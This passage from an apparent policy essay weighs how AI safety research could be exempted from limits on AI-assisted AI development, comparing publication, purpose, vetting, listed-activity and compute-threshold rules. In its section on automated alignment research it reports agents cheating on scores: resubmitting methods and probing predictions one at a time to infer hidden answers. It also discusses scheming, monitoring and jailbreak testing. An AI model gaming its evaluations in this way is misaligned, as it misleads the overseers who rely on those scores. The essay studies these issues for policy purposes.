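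Xie and colleagues' data on actual departures are less dramatic. They searched publication records for scientists with Chinese surnames who had started publishing in the United States and later switched to a Chinese institution, and counted 370 such moves in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The yearly count grew by about 90 people a year before 2018 and about 140 a year afterwards, which they describe as an acceleration. But the percentage growth rate fell from about 14% a year before 2018 to 12% afterwards. In engineering and computer science, it rose slightly, from 12% to 15%.

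So the departures after 2018 look much like a continuation of an older trend. China was offering returning scientists money, prestige and capable assistants, and the pandemic disrupted travel in both directions. The China Initiative may still have pushed some people to leave, but these figures don't distinguish them from people who would have left anyway.

Grant applications reflect what scientists did, not just what they told a survey they intended to do, and they allow a rough comparison between groups. Applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 17% between 2011 and 2020, and by 28% among Asian American scientists. But most of that period came before the China Initiative, and "Asian American" includes many people with no connection to China.

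*Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) summarises research finding that exchange between the US and China has slowed since 2019 and that many Chinese scientists have left. It also argues that the barriers go well beyond the China Initiative.

None of these figures counts AI researchers separately. Song-Chun Zhu, who had directed a centre for computer vision and machine learning at UCLA, was one of the scientists who left, and he became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A popular article on Chinese social media that thanked Donald Trump for sending such people home is weak evidence of why Zhu moved.

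### If the fields grew, how much was lost?

A sceptic can argue that the controls did little damage, since most open research continued. Cryptography is the best example. Between 1982 and 1988, authors sent the NSA roughly 80 papers a year for voluntary review, nearly as many as the whole field had been publishing each year when the system began. Some authors surely did not submit their papers, so the field had almost certainly grown. In the 1990s, the NSA's own journal, *Cryptolog 126*, noted the "ever-increasing mathematical sophistication" of cryptographers outside the agency.

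The sceptic can also say that some of the caution was intended, as when a laboratory gives up anthrax samples because it can't guard them. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents. Even the losses people complain about are sometimes hard to attribute to the rules. The scientists Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators had destroyed collections of microbes rather than register them, but Morse points out that collections also disappear when their funding runs out.

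The sceptic is right that the controls did not stop whole fields, but the growth of those fields doesn't show that no research was discouraged. Banks and the internet created huge demand for cryptography, and Congress spent heavily on pathogen research. Both fields might have grown faster without the restrictions. Growth in a field's total output can also hide the loss of particular topics. The researchers most likely to give up are those whose work is closest to what the rules prohibit, and safety researchers who study dangerous abilities would often be among them.

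The argument about intended caution also doesn't cover the university contracts, because every award that a university refused over a restrictive clause was a loss that NSDD-189 was meant to prevent. It doesn't cover a scientist who avoids a lawful grant for fear of making a mistake on the form, either. The evidence shows that such losses happened, but it isn't good enough to estimate their total.

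Delay may be the most serious problem for AI research, even though it was the least dramatic one in these cases. An anthrax researcher who waits two months for a contract can still study the same bacterium, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5. A safety team that spent the average 67 days negotiating a contract to study Fable 5 would have had 17 days left before the model was out of date.

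## Can alignment and interpretability work be told apart from work that makes AI more capable?

Alignment and interpretability work can often be told apart from work that makes AI more capable, but not always. People who audit a finished model, or look inside it for signs of deception, seldom make any model more capable. Training methods are much harder to classify, because a model that does what people intend is also a more useful product. Automated alignment research is harder still, since AI agents that run alignment experiments could run capability experiments with very few changes.

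### Safety research that made AI more useful

Training from human feedback, which helped turn language models into useful chatbots, began partly as alignment research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define for a computer even though people recognise it easily. A person compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learned to score clips in a way that predicted these choices. If two clips score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so a lead of one point means about a 73% chance. The robot then learned to move in ways that earned high scores, and mastered the backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

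The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave two reasons for the project. They cited the concern that an AI system's objectives might differ from people's values, and they wanted to extend reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to tasks that have no obvious score. Both reasons appear on the paper's first page, so an official classifying the project by its purpose would have found both.

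Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team used the method on GPT-3, a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers. Human raters preferred answers from a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

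The method improved safety. When an answer had to come from a supplied text, the retrained models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Whether the method also made them more capable depends on what "capable" means. Their scores fell on several standard tests, a drop the team called an "alignment tax", so they had not simply become cleverer. But capability research includes work that lets AI do the same job more cheaply, and a model less than a hundredth of the size is far cheaper to run.

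*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that this keeps happening because developers can't make much use of a system they can't control, so an unsolved alignment problem can hold back capability too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) is a current example. It describes training AI research agents to work better with people by having them practise with simulated humans, and promises agents that are "more capable and aligned". It also introduces HackBench, which tests whether research agents can find hacks, or ways of cheating on a task. The benchmark is plainly safety research, but the training method could count as either safety or capabilities work.

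Interpretability has had less effect on capability, but there is a documented case. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* used this idea to diagnose a weakness in a rival to the transformer and presented a new architecture, H3.

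Attention in transformers compares each word with the others, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models keep a running summary instead, which takes less computation for long texts, but they were worse at language. H3's designers gave small two-layer models an exercise based on induction heads, in which they had to repeat whatever had followed a special marker. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. The layer the designers then built to do the exercise also scored 100%, and it improved results on ordinary text.

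*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, predicted that H3 and a related architecture, Hyena, would probably not speed up AI much, though its author came to take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously. The prediction now looks a little too optimistic. In 2023, one of H3's designers helped create Mamba, which builds on H3, and companies including Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is hard to say how much of this the interpretability finding caused, because researchers had used similar memory exercises before anyone described induction heads.

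### Safety scores that rise with capability

A regulator who can't rely on a project's stated purpose might exempt work that raises a model's scores on safety tests. But Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* that capability gains can also raise these scores. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's score on it as its capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100%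 means that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
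| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four benchmarks in the table were therefore tied to general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test is. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to general capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model.

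Whether a safety measure also tracks capability can depend on the formula used. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term, which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model can therefore improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated.

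These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, so the exact percentages are out of date. They also compare finished models rather than measure what a research project contributes. A project that makes one model more truthful without otherwise changing its abilities is safety research, even if scores on truthfulness benchmarks usually rise with capability. The study left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks. This is still a weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, calls evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems.

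Ren and colleagues would count work as safety research only if tests can separate its benefits from a general gain in capability. This rule is better than trusting a benchmark's name, but it requires measuring the model's capability before and after the work.

### Where the line is easier to draw

Much safety research doesn't need a test to distinguish it from capabilities work, because it doesn't change the model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which kinds of safety research could advance dangerous capabilities if rival countries worked on them together. They were least worried about shared safety protocols and verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used. They thought evaluations were also unlikely to advance capabilities directly.

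Evaluations can indirectly make AI more capable. They give developers a target, and evaluators also look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which markedly improved results on many tasks. Developers have built this into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A test for deception carries less of this risk than a test of how well a model can do AI research, because a developer who aims for a good score on the deception test should end up with a more honest model.

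Some AI companies use interpretability to supplement their alignment evaluations, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but it is unclear how much practical value the techniques add beyond other methods. If researchers still struggle to show that interpretability helps with safety, it has probably not done much for capability either. This could change as the techniques improve. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on how abilities form during training, which could give developers early warning that a model is learning to deceive or hack. The same knowledge might also show them how to make a useful ability appear sooner.

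A rule also doesn't have to classify every project correctly. The copyright exemption for security research has lasted even though knowing about a flaw can help a thief as well as the manufacturer. Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in the week the company measured. Even if half of that work also helped capability, a limit that exempted all of it would still restrict most capability research. This argument fails if companies can relabel other projects as safety research without outsiders noticing.

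An official could exempt nearly all academic experiments because of their small scale, without asking what they are for. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. One of Nvidia's H200 chips performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so a university laboratory with eight of them would need about 40 years to reach the threshold.

But a size limit would miss some important capability research, because good ideas can come from small experiments. H3's designers found the weakness in state space models by testing two-layer networks. Size is also a poor guide inside AI companies, where safety researchers have good reason to work on the largest models.

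### How AI agents do alignment research

The distinction matters most for automated alignment research, which some researchers hope to rely on heavily. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps people study how to align the next, with people delegating more of the research each time. The work ends in an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (secretly working against its developers).

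A system built with Anthropic's support shows how far the experimental part has come. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to correct, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, people chose a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three to five public benchmarks, and kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

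In each run, four agents first survey the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web, ranks a few possible training methods and picks one. Before training anything, it writes a short paper explaining the method, and it can't revise the paper once it has results.

Another copy of Claude checks the code. It rejects methods that copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use benchmark data. If the code passes, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single H200. A separate program then scores the result by the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed:

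(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The evaluation combines the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so the overall score is zero unless the model improves on every benchmark. It also disqualifies any method that significantly harms the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. After each attempt, the agent posts its result and code on a shared forum and starts again, for up to 48 hours.

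On all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and between them they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received.

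A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Agents in Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervisors had cheated more inventively. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

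The August project also included a trial much closer to how companies build new models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, so the result is weaker evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover. Even so, one AI model did a useful part of the work of producing a stronger one, which is what many of the proposed limits are about.

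### What a capability team could reuse

The agent would also work for capability research without changes, because Claude Opus 4.8 is a general-purpose model. One company researcher told Field and colleagues in 2025 that a model very good at coding is already most of the way to being very good at machine-learning research.

A capability team would need to give the experiment loop a different target. The scoring program already tests mathematics and general knowledge, to make sure that training hasn't damaged them. The team could make one of those tests the goal and keep most of the remaining code, which is public. Chen and colleagues make the general point in their survey of self-improving AI that "improvement" always depends on the evaluator that defines what is better. In single trial runs against flattery, the agents did about six percentage points worse without the shared forum and about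 nine points worse without the literature survey, and neither of these parts has anything to do with alignment.

The loop may even suit capability research better. Anthropic writes in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its account of the April experiment, that it chose a problem with one objective measure of success, and that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research does. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, even with the same tools.

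The training methods vary in how much they could help capability work. To defend against jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the internal pattern that makes a model refuse, which wouldn't make a model better at mathematics. 95% of their methods against power-seeking trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers can use that technique to teach almost any skill, but it was already well known, so a capability team would learn little from its use here.

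The methods from the April experiment are more useful for capability, because they help a strong model learn from unreliable labels. The agents developed the best method on chat data. When Anthropic applied it to judging mathematical answers, it closed 94% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the best the strong model could do. For judging computer code, it closed 47%. A model that judges mathematical answers well can help train another model to solve problems. The practical benefit is still uncertain, since a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement.

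In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop that attacks a model, uses the successful attacks to find a better training recipe, and keeps the new version only if safety improves and the model still follows instructions and answers harmless requests. The loop then repeats on the new version. Across four models, the average success rate of a type of attack not used in training fell from 86% to 31%. The researchers call this "recursive safety improvement", though people fixed the search procedure and the tests in advance. Depending on the definition, a ban on recursive self-improvement could easily cover it.

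Both systems already measure whether their methods harm a model's abilities. A safety exemption could also require checking whether the methods improve those abilities, and exclude any that do so substantially. This would catch a team that had quietly changed the target to mathematics, but it would miss some advances that make models more useful. InstructGPT, the retrained GPT-3, was much more useful than the original, but it would have passed a check based on the standard tests on which its scores fell.

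*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes controls that depend less on the research topic. In a government-run AI project, a board would limit the authority of automated research systems, and oversight would increase as those systems sped up the research. The project would also plan how to use them for safety. These controls would avoid some arguments about whether work counts as safety or capabilities research, but applying them requires people who can see the whole experiment, so a filter that checks one request at a time could not do it.

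### Research types, from easiest to hardest to separate

This ranking is a judgement based mainly on whether the work changes a model and how useful its results would be to a capability team.

1. Audits and verification. The auditor leaves the model unchanged and produces a report on whether the developer's claims are true.
2. Tests for bad behaviour, such as deception. Developers may train towards a better score, but that should make the model safer, provided the score doesn't simply rise with capability.
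3. Interpretability of finished models. The researcher only observes the model or alters it temporarily. Findings occasionally inspire new designs, as with H3, but nobody can reliably predict which ones will.
4. Tests of dangerous abilities, especially AI research skills. These give developers a target, and the techniques that bring out a model's best performance can go straight into a product.
5. Monitoring and containing AI agents. A better monitor doesn't make an agent cleverer, but it may let a company trust the agent with more of its capability research.
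6. Research on how abilities form during training. Knowing when a dangerous ability appears is close to knowing how to produce a useful one.
7. Training against a particular fault. This changes the model and often uses general techniques, though tests before and after can show whether its other abilities have grown.
8. Training models to follow intentions or learn from weak supervision. Success makes the model more useful almost by definition, and the gain may not appear in standard tests.
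9. Building automated alignment researchers. The agent and most of the loop work equally well for capability research, and a team can switch between the two by changing the benchmark.

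## Which kind of exemption would work for AI safety research?

The most workable exemption would probably combine a published list of permitted activities with a computing threshold for small projects. Large automated alignment projects would need individual approval from someone other than the company running them. An exemption based only on publication, stated purpose or credentials would either stop much safety research or let companies continue capability research by calling it safety research.

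### Five test cases

Suppose a law forbids the use of AI agents for AI research and development unless the project is exempt. Each of these projects uses agents:

- A student studies the inside of an open-weight model and plans to publish the results.
- An outside evaluator fine-tunes a copy of a company's model to remove its refusals, then tests whether it can help with hacking or AI research. The evaluator will publish its conclusions but not the methods that worked best.
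- A company's agents run thousands of alignment experiments, and the company keeps some of the results private.
- A company builds a filter to remove dangerous texts, such as instructions for growing pathogens, from the data for a frontier training run. The run itself is legal because people do the rest of the engineering.
- A company looks for a cheaper way to train models. It calls this safety research because its safety team could then afford more experiments.

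A good exemption would cover the first four projects and exclude the cheaper training method. It would cover the alignment experiments only under supervision, since the agents could switch to capability research if someone changed the benchmark. It would cover the data filter but not the rest of the training run.

### Publication

An exemption for work that researchers will publish would copy the fundamental research exclusion. Researchers would decide for themselves whether they qualify. They could show this with a contract that leaves them free to publish and, eventually, with a paper.

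This suits the student, but the evaluator would have to choose between the exemption and keeping a dangerous method private. The company's private alignment experiments would not qualify, but the cheaper training method would if the company meant to publish it. A deadline for publication would make false promises to publish harder to sustain, but it would put more pressure on the evaluator to release its methods.

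### Purpose

The copyright exemption for good-faith security research depends on the researcher's purpose. Researchers decide for themselves whether they qualify, though a court may later review that judgment. For AI safety research, evidence of purpose could include a plan written before the experiment, the measurements the team chose and the people who received the results. An inspector should be suspicious of a project that is presented as deception research but measures only training speed.

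A company can prepare for that inspection. For example, a team working on cheaper training could add a test for deception to its plan with almost no extra work. The inspection might also exclude researchers who are honest about their mixed motives, such as those who developed training from human feedback in 2017 and gave both a safety reason and a capability reason for it.

Interviews would be harder to fake than plans. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to check whether people still understand what their agents are doing. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI assistance. An inspector could use the same interview to ask why the team ran those experiments and what it will do with the results.

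### Vetted people and institutions

One kind of exemption depends on who is doing the work. In June 2026, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Security clearance for pathogen researchers also depends on the person. With this kind of exemption, an agency or company decides who qualifies before the work begins, using identity documents and a record of past work.

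Officials like this approach because they can check an organisation once instead of judging each of its projects. But an approved company could run its training-efficiency project under the same approval. The student would probably need an approved supervisor, and a self-taught researcher with no institution might be unable to qualify.

### Listed activities

In 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted two activities by name: reporting software flaws and responding to cyberattacks. A similar list for AI safety might include recording a finished model's activations, filtering training data, and fine-tuning a copy of a model for a test and then deleting the copy. An agency would write the list, and researchers would compare their projects with it. Inspectors could check the AI agents' logs against the list without having to prove anyone's motive.

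A company could try to break a restricted project into permitted pieces. It might fine-tune a hundred copies of a model "for testing", delete them, and use what it learned to train the next model. The agency's list would also exclude any safety method invented later.

Article VIII, the research section of the model treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, lists restricted activities rather than permitted ones. New safety methods are then allowed until someone adds them to the list, but so are new capability methods. A government that thinks a runaway cycle could start soon should prefer a list of permitted activities, even though that list will block some good research.

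Either list may miss the danger it is meant to prevent. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who thought that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". That is a good reason to revise a list often, but a weaker reason to have no list, because researchers can't follow a rule as vague as the risk itself.

### Computing thresholds

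Export officials in the 1990s quickly approved software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits, and the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a fixed amount of retraining. Under a similar exemption for AI research, regulators would check computing records and would not have to judge what the work was for.

A compute threshold is hard to set. The 1,601 half-hour training attempts in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated alignment project would total about 3 × 10²¹ operations if the H200 chips ran at top speed, not counting the agents' own computing. This is roughly 1/3,500 of the 10²⁵ operations at which the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would apply. A threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore exempt the whole project, but also a capability project of the same size. A threshold of 10²¹ would stop both, and a student with a single H200 could reach it in 12 days.

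The data filter might stay below the higher threshold if officials counted it separately from the training run. A language model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token (a word or part of a word), so a filter with a billion parameters would need about 3 × 10²² operations to process 15 trillion tokens.

Companies could split a large project among subsidiaries or cloud accounts, so the law would have to count related jobs together. A threshold would also exclude safety research on the largest models, where some dangerous behaviour may first appear. It would need regular revision, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation. If efficiency doubled every year, then in three years 10²⁵ operations could train a model that would take 8 × 10²⁵ today.

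Bodkin and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Lifland and others that would cap computing power for capability research only and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The cap effectively exempts safety research, but someone would have to sort computing jobs by purpose. The waiting period requires no sorting, but it would apply to safety researchers too.

### The cases compared

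| Project | Publication | Purpose | Vetted people | Listed activities | Computing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student studying an open-weight model | Exempt | Exempt | Only with an approved supervisor or university | Exempt | Exempt |
| Evaluator fine-tuning a model | Only the part it publishes | Exempt | Exempt if approved | Exempt if it deletes the copy | Exempt, unless the model's original training counts |
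| Company's alignment agents | Only the part it publishes | Exempt if inspectors believe the company | Exempt if the company is approved | Only if the list includes automated research | Exempt on small models |
| Safety filter for training data | Not exempt if private | Exempt | Exempt if the company is approved | Exempt | Exempt if counted separately from the run |
| Cheaper training method | Exempt if the company means to publish | Exempt if inspectors accept the label | Exempt if the company is approved | Not exempt | Exempt while the experiments are small |

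The list is the only design that reliably excludes the cheaper training method. But this comparison makes the list look better than it is, because anyone who writes a list with five cases in mind can get all five right. The list would do worse on a project that nobody expected.

A threshold would help with that problem by exempting small projects whether or not they are on the list. It would also exempt some small capability experiments. That may be tolerable for a student who runs a few experiments, but a company's agents can run thousands, so their threshold should apply to the total across all their experiments and be fairly low. A company that exceeded it would need approval for its automated alignment research.

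### How existing vetting programmes work

AI companies already vet outsiders who want help with dangerous subjects. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and verified professionals can get versions with looser filters. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access on October 6, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms:

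| Level | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None, since Anthropic reviews each one with the US government |

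These waits are short compared with those in pathogen research. Two weeks is still about a fifth of the 69 days between the releases of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but approval covers new models, so a researcher doesn't have to wait again for each release. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that its author got approval within three hours under an earlier, simpler version of the programme, and that Anthropic seemed to look for public work connected with a particular organisation.

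The programme makes some allowance for small groups. A testing firm can normally qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with security certificates, and has a recent report or client reference. The registration requirement means that a new firm has to wait a year, however good its staff are.

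Anthropic would find it harder to write such a list for alignment research, which has no standard certificates and no public register of discoveries like the one for software flaws. Reviewers would probably rely on applicants' publications and employers, which would favour established groups.

Security requirements add to the cost. For Red Team Access, an organisation must run background checks, control its staff's devices, and limit outgoing network connections. A university laboratory where students work on their own laptops would have to change how it operates. Pathogen researchers complained about paying for guards and cameras out of research money, and safety researchers might make the same complaint about network controls.

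Nationality alone does not exclude anyone from the programme. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company accepts government photo identification from most countries. But an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the technology or compel access to it. These concerns are reasonable when a group's government can demand its passwords, but they mean that a foreign safety group could lose access because of its government's laws, regardless of its own conduct.

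Approval changes only the cybersecurity filters, so it would not lift a filter on AI development.

Access for biologists took longer. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company was still setting up a programme with the US government in August and had just enrolled its first participants. In September, IntuitionLabs (2026), a software company serving the drug industry, described the programme as invite-only. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply on November 9, five months after Fable 5's launch. A law that relies on vetting should therefore not take effect until researchers can apply and get an answer.

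Anthropic also supports scientists through a plan that is open only to principal investigators at academic or nonprofit institutions, who can add the researchers in their laboratories. The student could join this way without a separate record of achievement, but an independent researcher without a laboratory would not qualify.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, and to show that their research fits their institution's mission. The mission requirement works fairly well in biology, where a cancer hospital's request for help with a plant virus would look suspicious. It would work less well for AI companies, whose missions cover both alignment and capability research.

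### When the developer decides what counts as safety

Anthropic sells tools to outside safety researchers, competes with some of their employers, and makes the models that many of them study. If it also decides which work counts as safety research, it may favour projects that improve Claude over those that help a rival or embarrass the company, even without any dishonest intent. For example, an evaluator who wants to show that Claude deceives its users has to make Claude misbehave, and the company's reviewers could easily mistake that for misuse.

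Anthropic's consumer terms give it considerable discretion to restrict AI research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post by someone who talked to many safety researchers after the launch, quotes the terms as forbidding customers to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". According to the post, this is broad enough to restrict any kind of AI research. The clause could also be read as covering only models that compete with Claude, but Anthropic is the first to choose between these readings when it decides whether to suspend an account.

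The post's larger complaint is that a small group at Anthropic moved AI research overnight from ordinary use into a category alongside bioterrorism and cyberattacks. It also warns that a hidden safeguard could expand without anyone outside the company noticing. Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible, which made unnoticed expansion harder, but users can see only when it stops them, not the rule it applies.

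Data retention makes the conflict worse. The cyber programme normally requires Anthropic to keep participants' data so the company can check for misuse. If a safety programme had the same condition, evaluators might have to leave unpublished findings about Claude on Anthropic's computers. An outside body could hold the records instead and show Anthropic only those related to a suspected violation.

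Developers have a good claim to some part in the decision. They know their own models best, pay for the computing power, and can correct a filter in weeks. Moving the decision to a government would not remove the conflict of interest, since officials may favour particular companies or want to avoid embarrassment. The Institute for Progress lists avoiding "a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused" among its criteria for near-term policy.

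One possible compromise is a panel modeled on the appeals committee that the cryptography study group proposed in 1981, on which the NSA would have chosen a minority of the members. The developer could likewise choose a minority of the panel, and those members would explain the risks without controlling the decision. Unlike the 1981 committee's decisions, the panel's would need to be binding, because a researcher can publish a paper against the NSA's advice but can't use a model that the developer has switched off.

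### Catching relabelled projects

Random inspections would work better against widespread cheating than against a single important violation. Suppose inspectors examine a random 5% of a company's exempt projects and always recognise a false label. A company that mislabels 50 projects would have a 92% chance of being caught at least once, while a company that mislabels only one important project would have a 5% chance.

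Inspectors should therefore examine all the largest automated projects, with before-and-after tests of any model that a project changes, and sample the rest.

A law could also reduce the reward for cheating by restricting how companies use the results of exempt research. A company that discovered a cheaper training method during exempt alignment research would need approval before using it in a frontier training run. Inspectors could check the run's code for the method. Researchers would still remember what they had learned, but a company would gain less from relabelling a project as safety research if it couldn't openly use the results.

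Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, a failed audit stops only the affected research and any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures have wider consequences, and the team can appeal. This would suit a safety exemption well, because an alignment team would not have to stop all its work over one doubtful experiment.

### Deadlines, appeals and honest mistakes

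A researcher should be able to tell from the rule whether a project qualifies. The written scope should include examples close to the boundary, because obvious cases don't need explaining. For instance, it could allow an evaluator to fine-tune a copy of a model to measure its hacking skills, but not to pass that copy to a product team.

Researchers need a ruling on doubtful cases within days or weeks. A target alone is not enough, since Anthropic set a two-week target and was already missing it in the programme's first months. The law could treat small projects as approved if the agency hasn't replied within, say, 14 days, which would give the agency a reason to rule on time. It should not do this for large automated projects, because a company could flood the agency with applications and wait for the deadline to pass.

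An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. Anthropic's cyber programme lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps if they have found better evidence but not if the reviewer misunderstood the project. Members can also dispute individual blocks by filling in a form, and Fintable (2026) reproduces a September email in which Anthropic promised to review the specific block. But Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its rules for giving scientists free credits make judging decisions "final and binding". That is reasonable when the company is giving something away, but a researcher whose experiment would otherwise be illegal needs the right to challenge a refusal, in court if necessary.

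Error rates would show whether the exemption works, and they don't have to be expensive to measure. Independent reviewers could examine 400 randomly chosen refusals and estimate the share that were mistaken to within about five percentage points. They would need a different test for capability projects that were wrongly approved, such as submitting disguised ones and counting how many the agency approved. The results should be public, with separate error rates for small and foreign applicants, because a low average could hide a high rate for them.

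The Copyright Office reviews its security exemption every three years. That would be too slow for AI, since Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. A review every six months would be more useful, and the list would expire after two years so that an outdated version could not continue by default. Researchers would also need a promise that they could finish projects already under way, unless the agency found a serious danger.

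Honest mistakes need protection because researchers who fear punishment for them will avoid permitted work too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to respond to a suspected violation with anything from a warning to terminating the account. A law could be more predictable if researchers who had described their project accurately, kept records and stopped when told to would be corrected rather than prosecuted. Those who lied about the project would lose the protection. This would give companies a reason to declare work that might not qualify instead of hiding it.

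### Should there be an exemption during a halt?

A government that saw signs of a runaway cycle might halt all AI-assisted AI development, and some people would then oppose any exemption for safety research. Agents doing alignment research might themselves be dangerous, and inspectors can confirm that a cluster is idle far more easily than they can confirm that it is running only safety research. An exemption would also keep a company's staff, agents and software ready to resume capability research at any moment.

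This argument is strong for large automated projects during a short halt. Losing two weeks of alignment experiments does little harm compared with leaving possibly compromised agents running. The argument is much weaker for a student studying an old open-weight model by hand, who adds almost nothing to the danger and doesn't need the company's cluster. A halt could stop agents and large computing jobs while letting work like the student's continue.

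The argument also weakens as the halt gets longer. If the halt can end only when researchers understand what went wrong, someone has to investigate during it. When OpenAI paused some of its Astra training in the summer of 2026, it kept mainly safety and security tests running, though it chose the tests itself. During a longer halt, inspectors could grant a very small exemption by approving a few investigations, one at a time, on isolated machines and keeping everything else switched off.

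### If no exemption works

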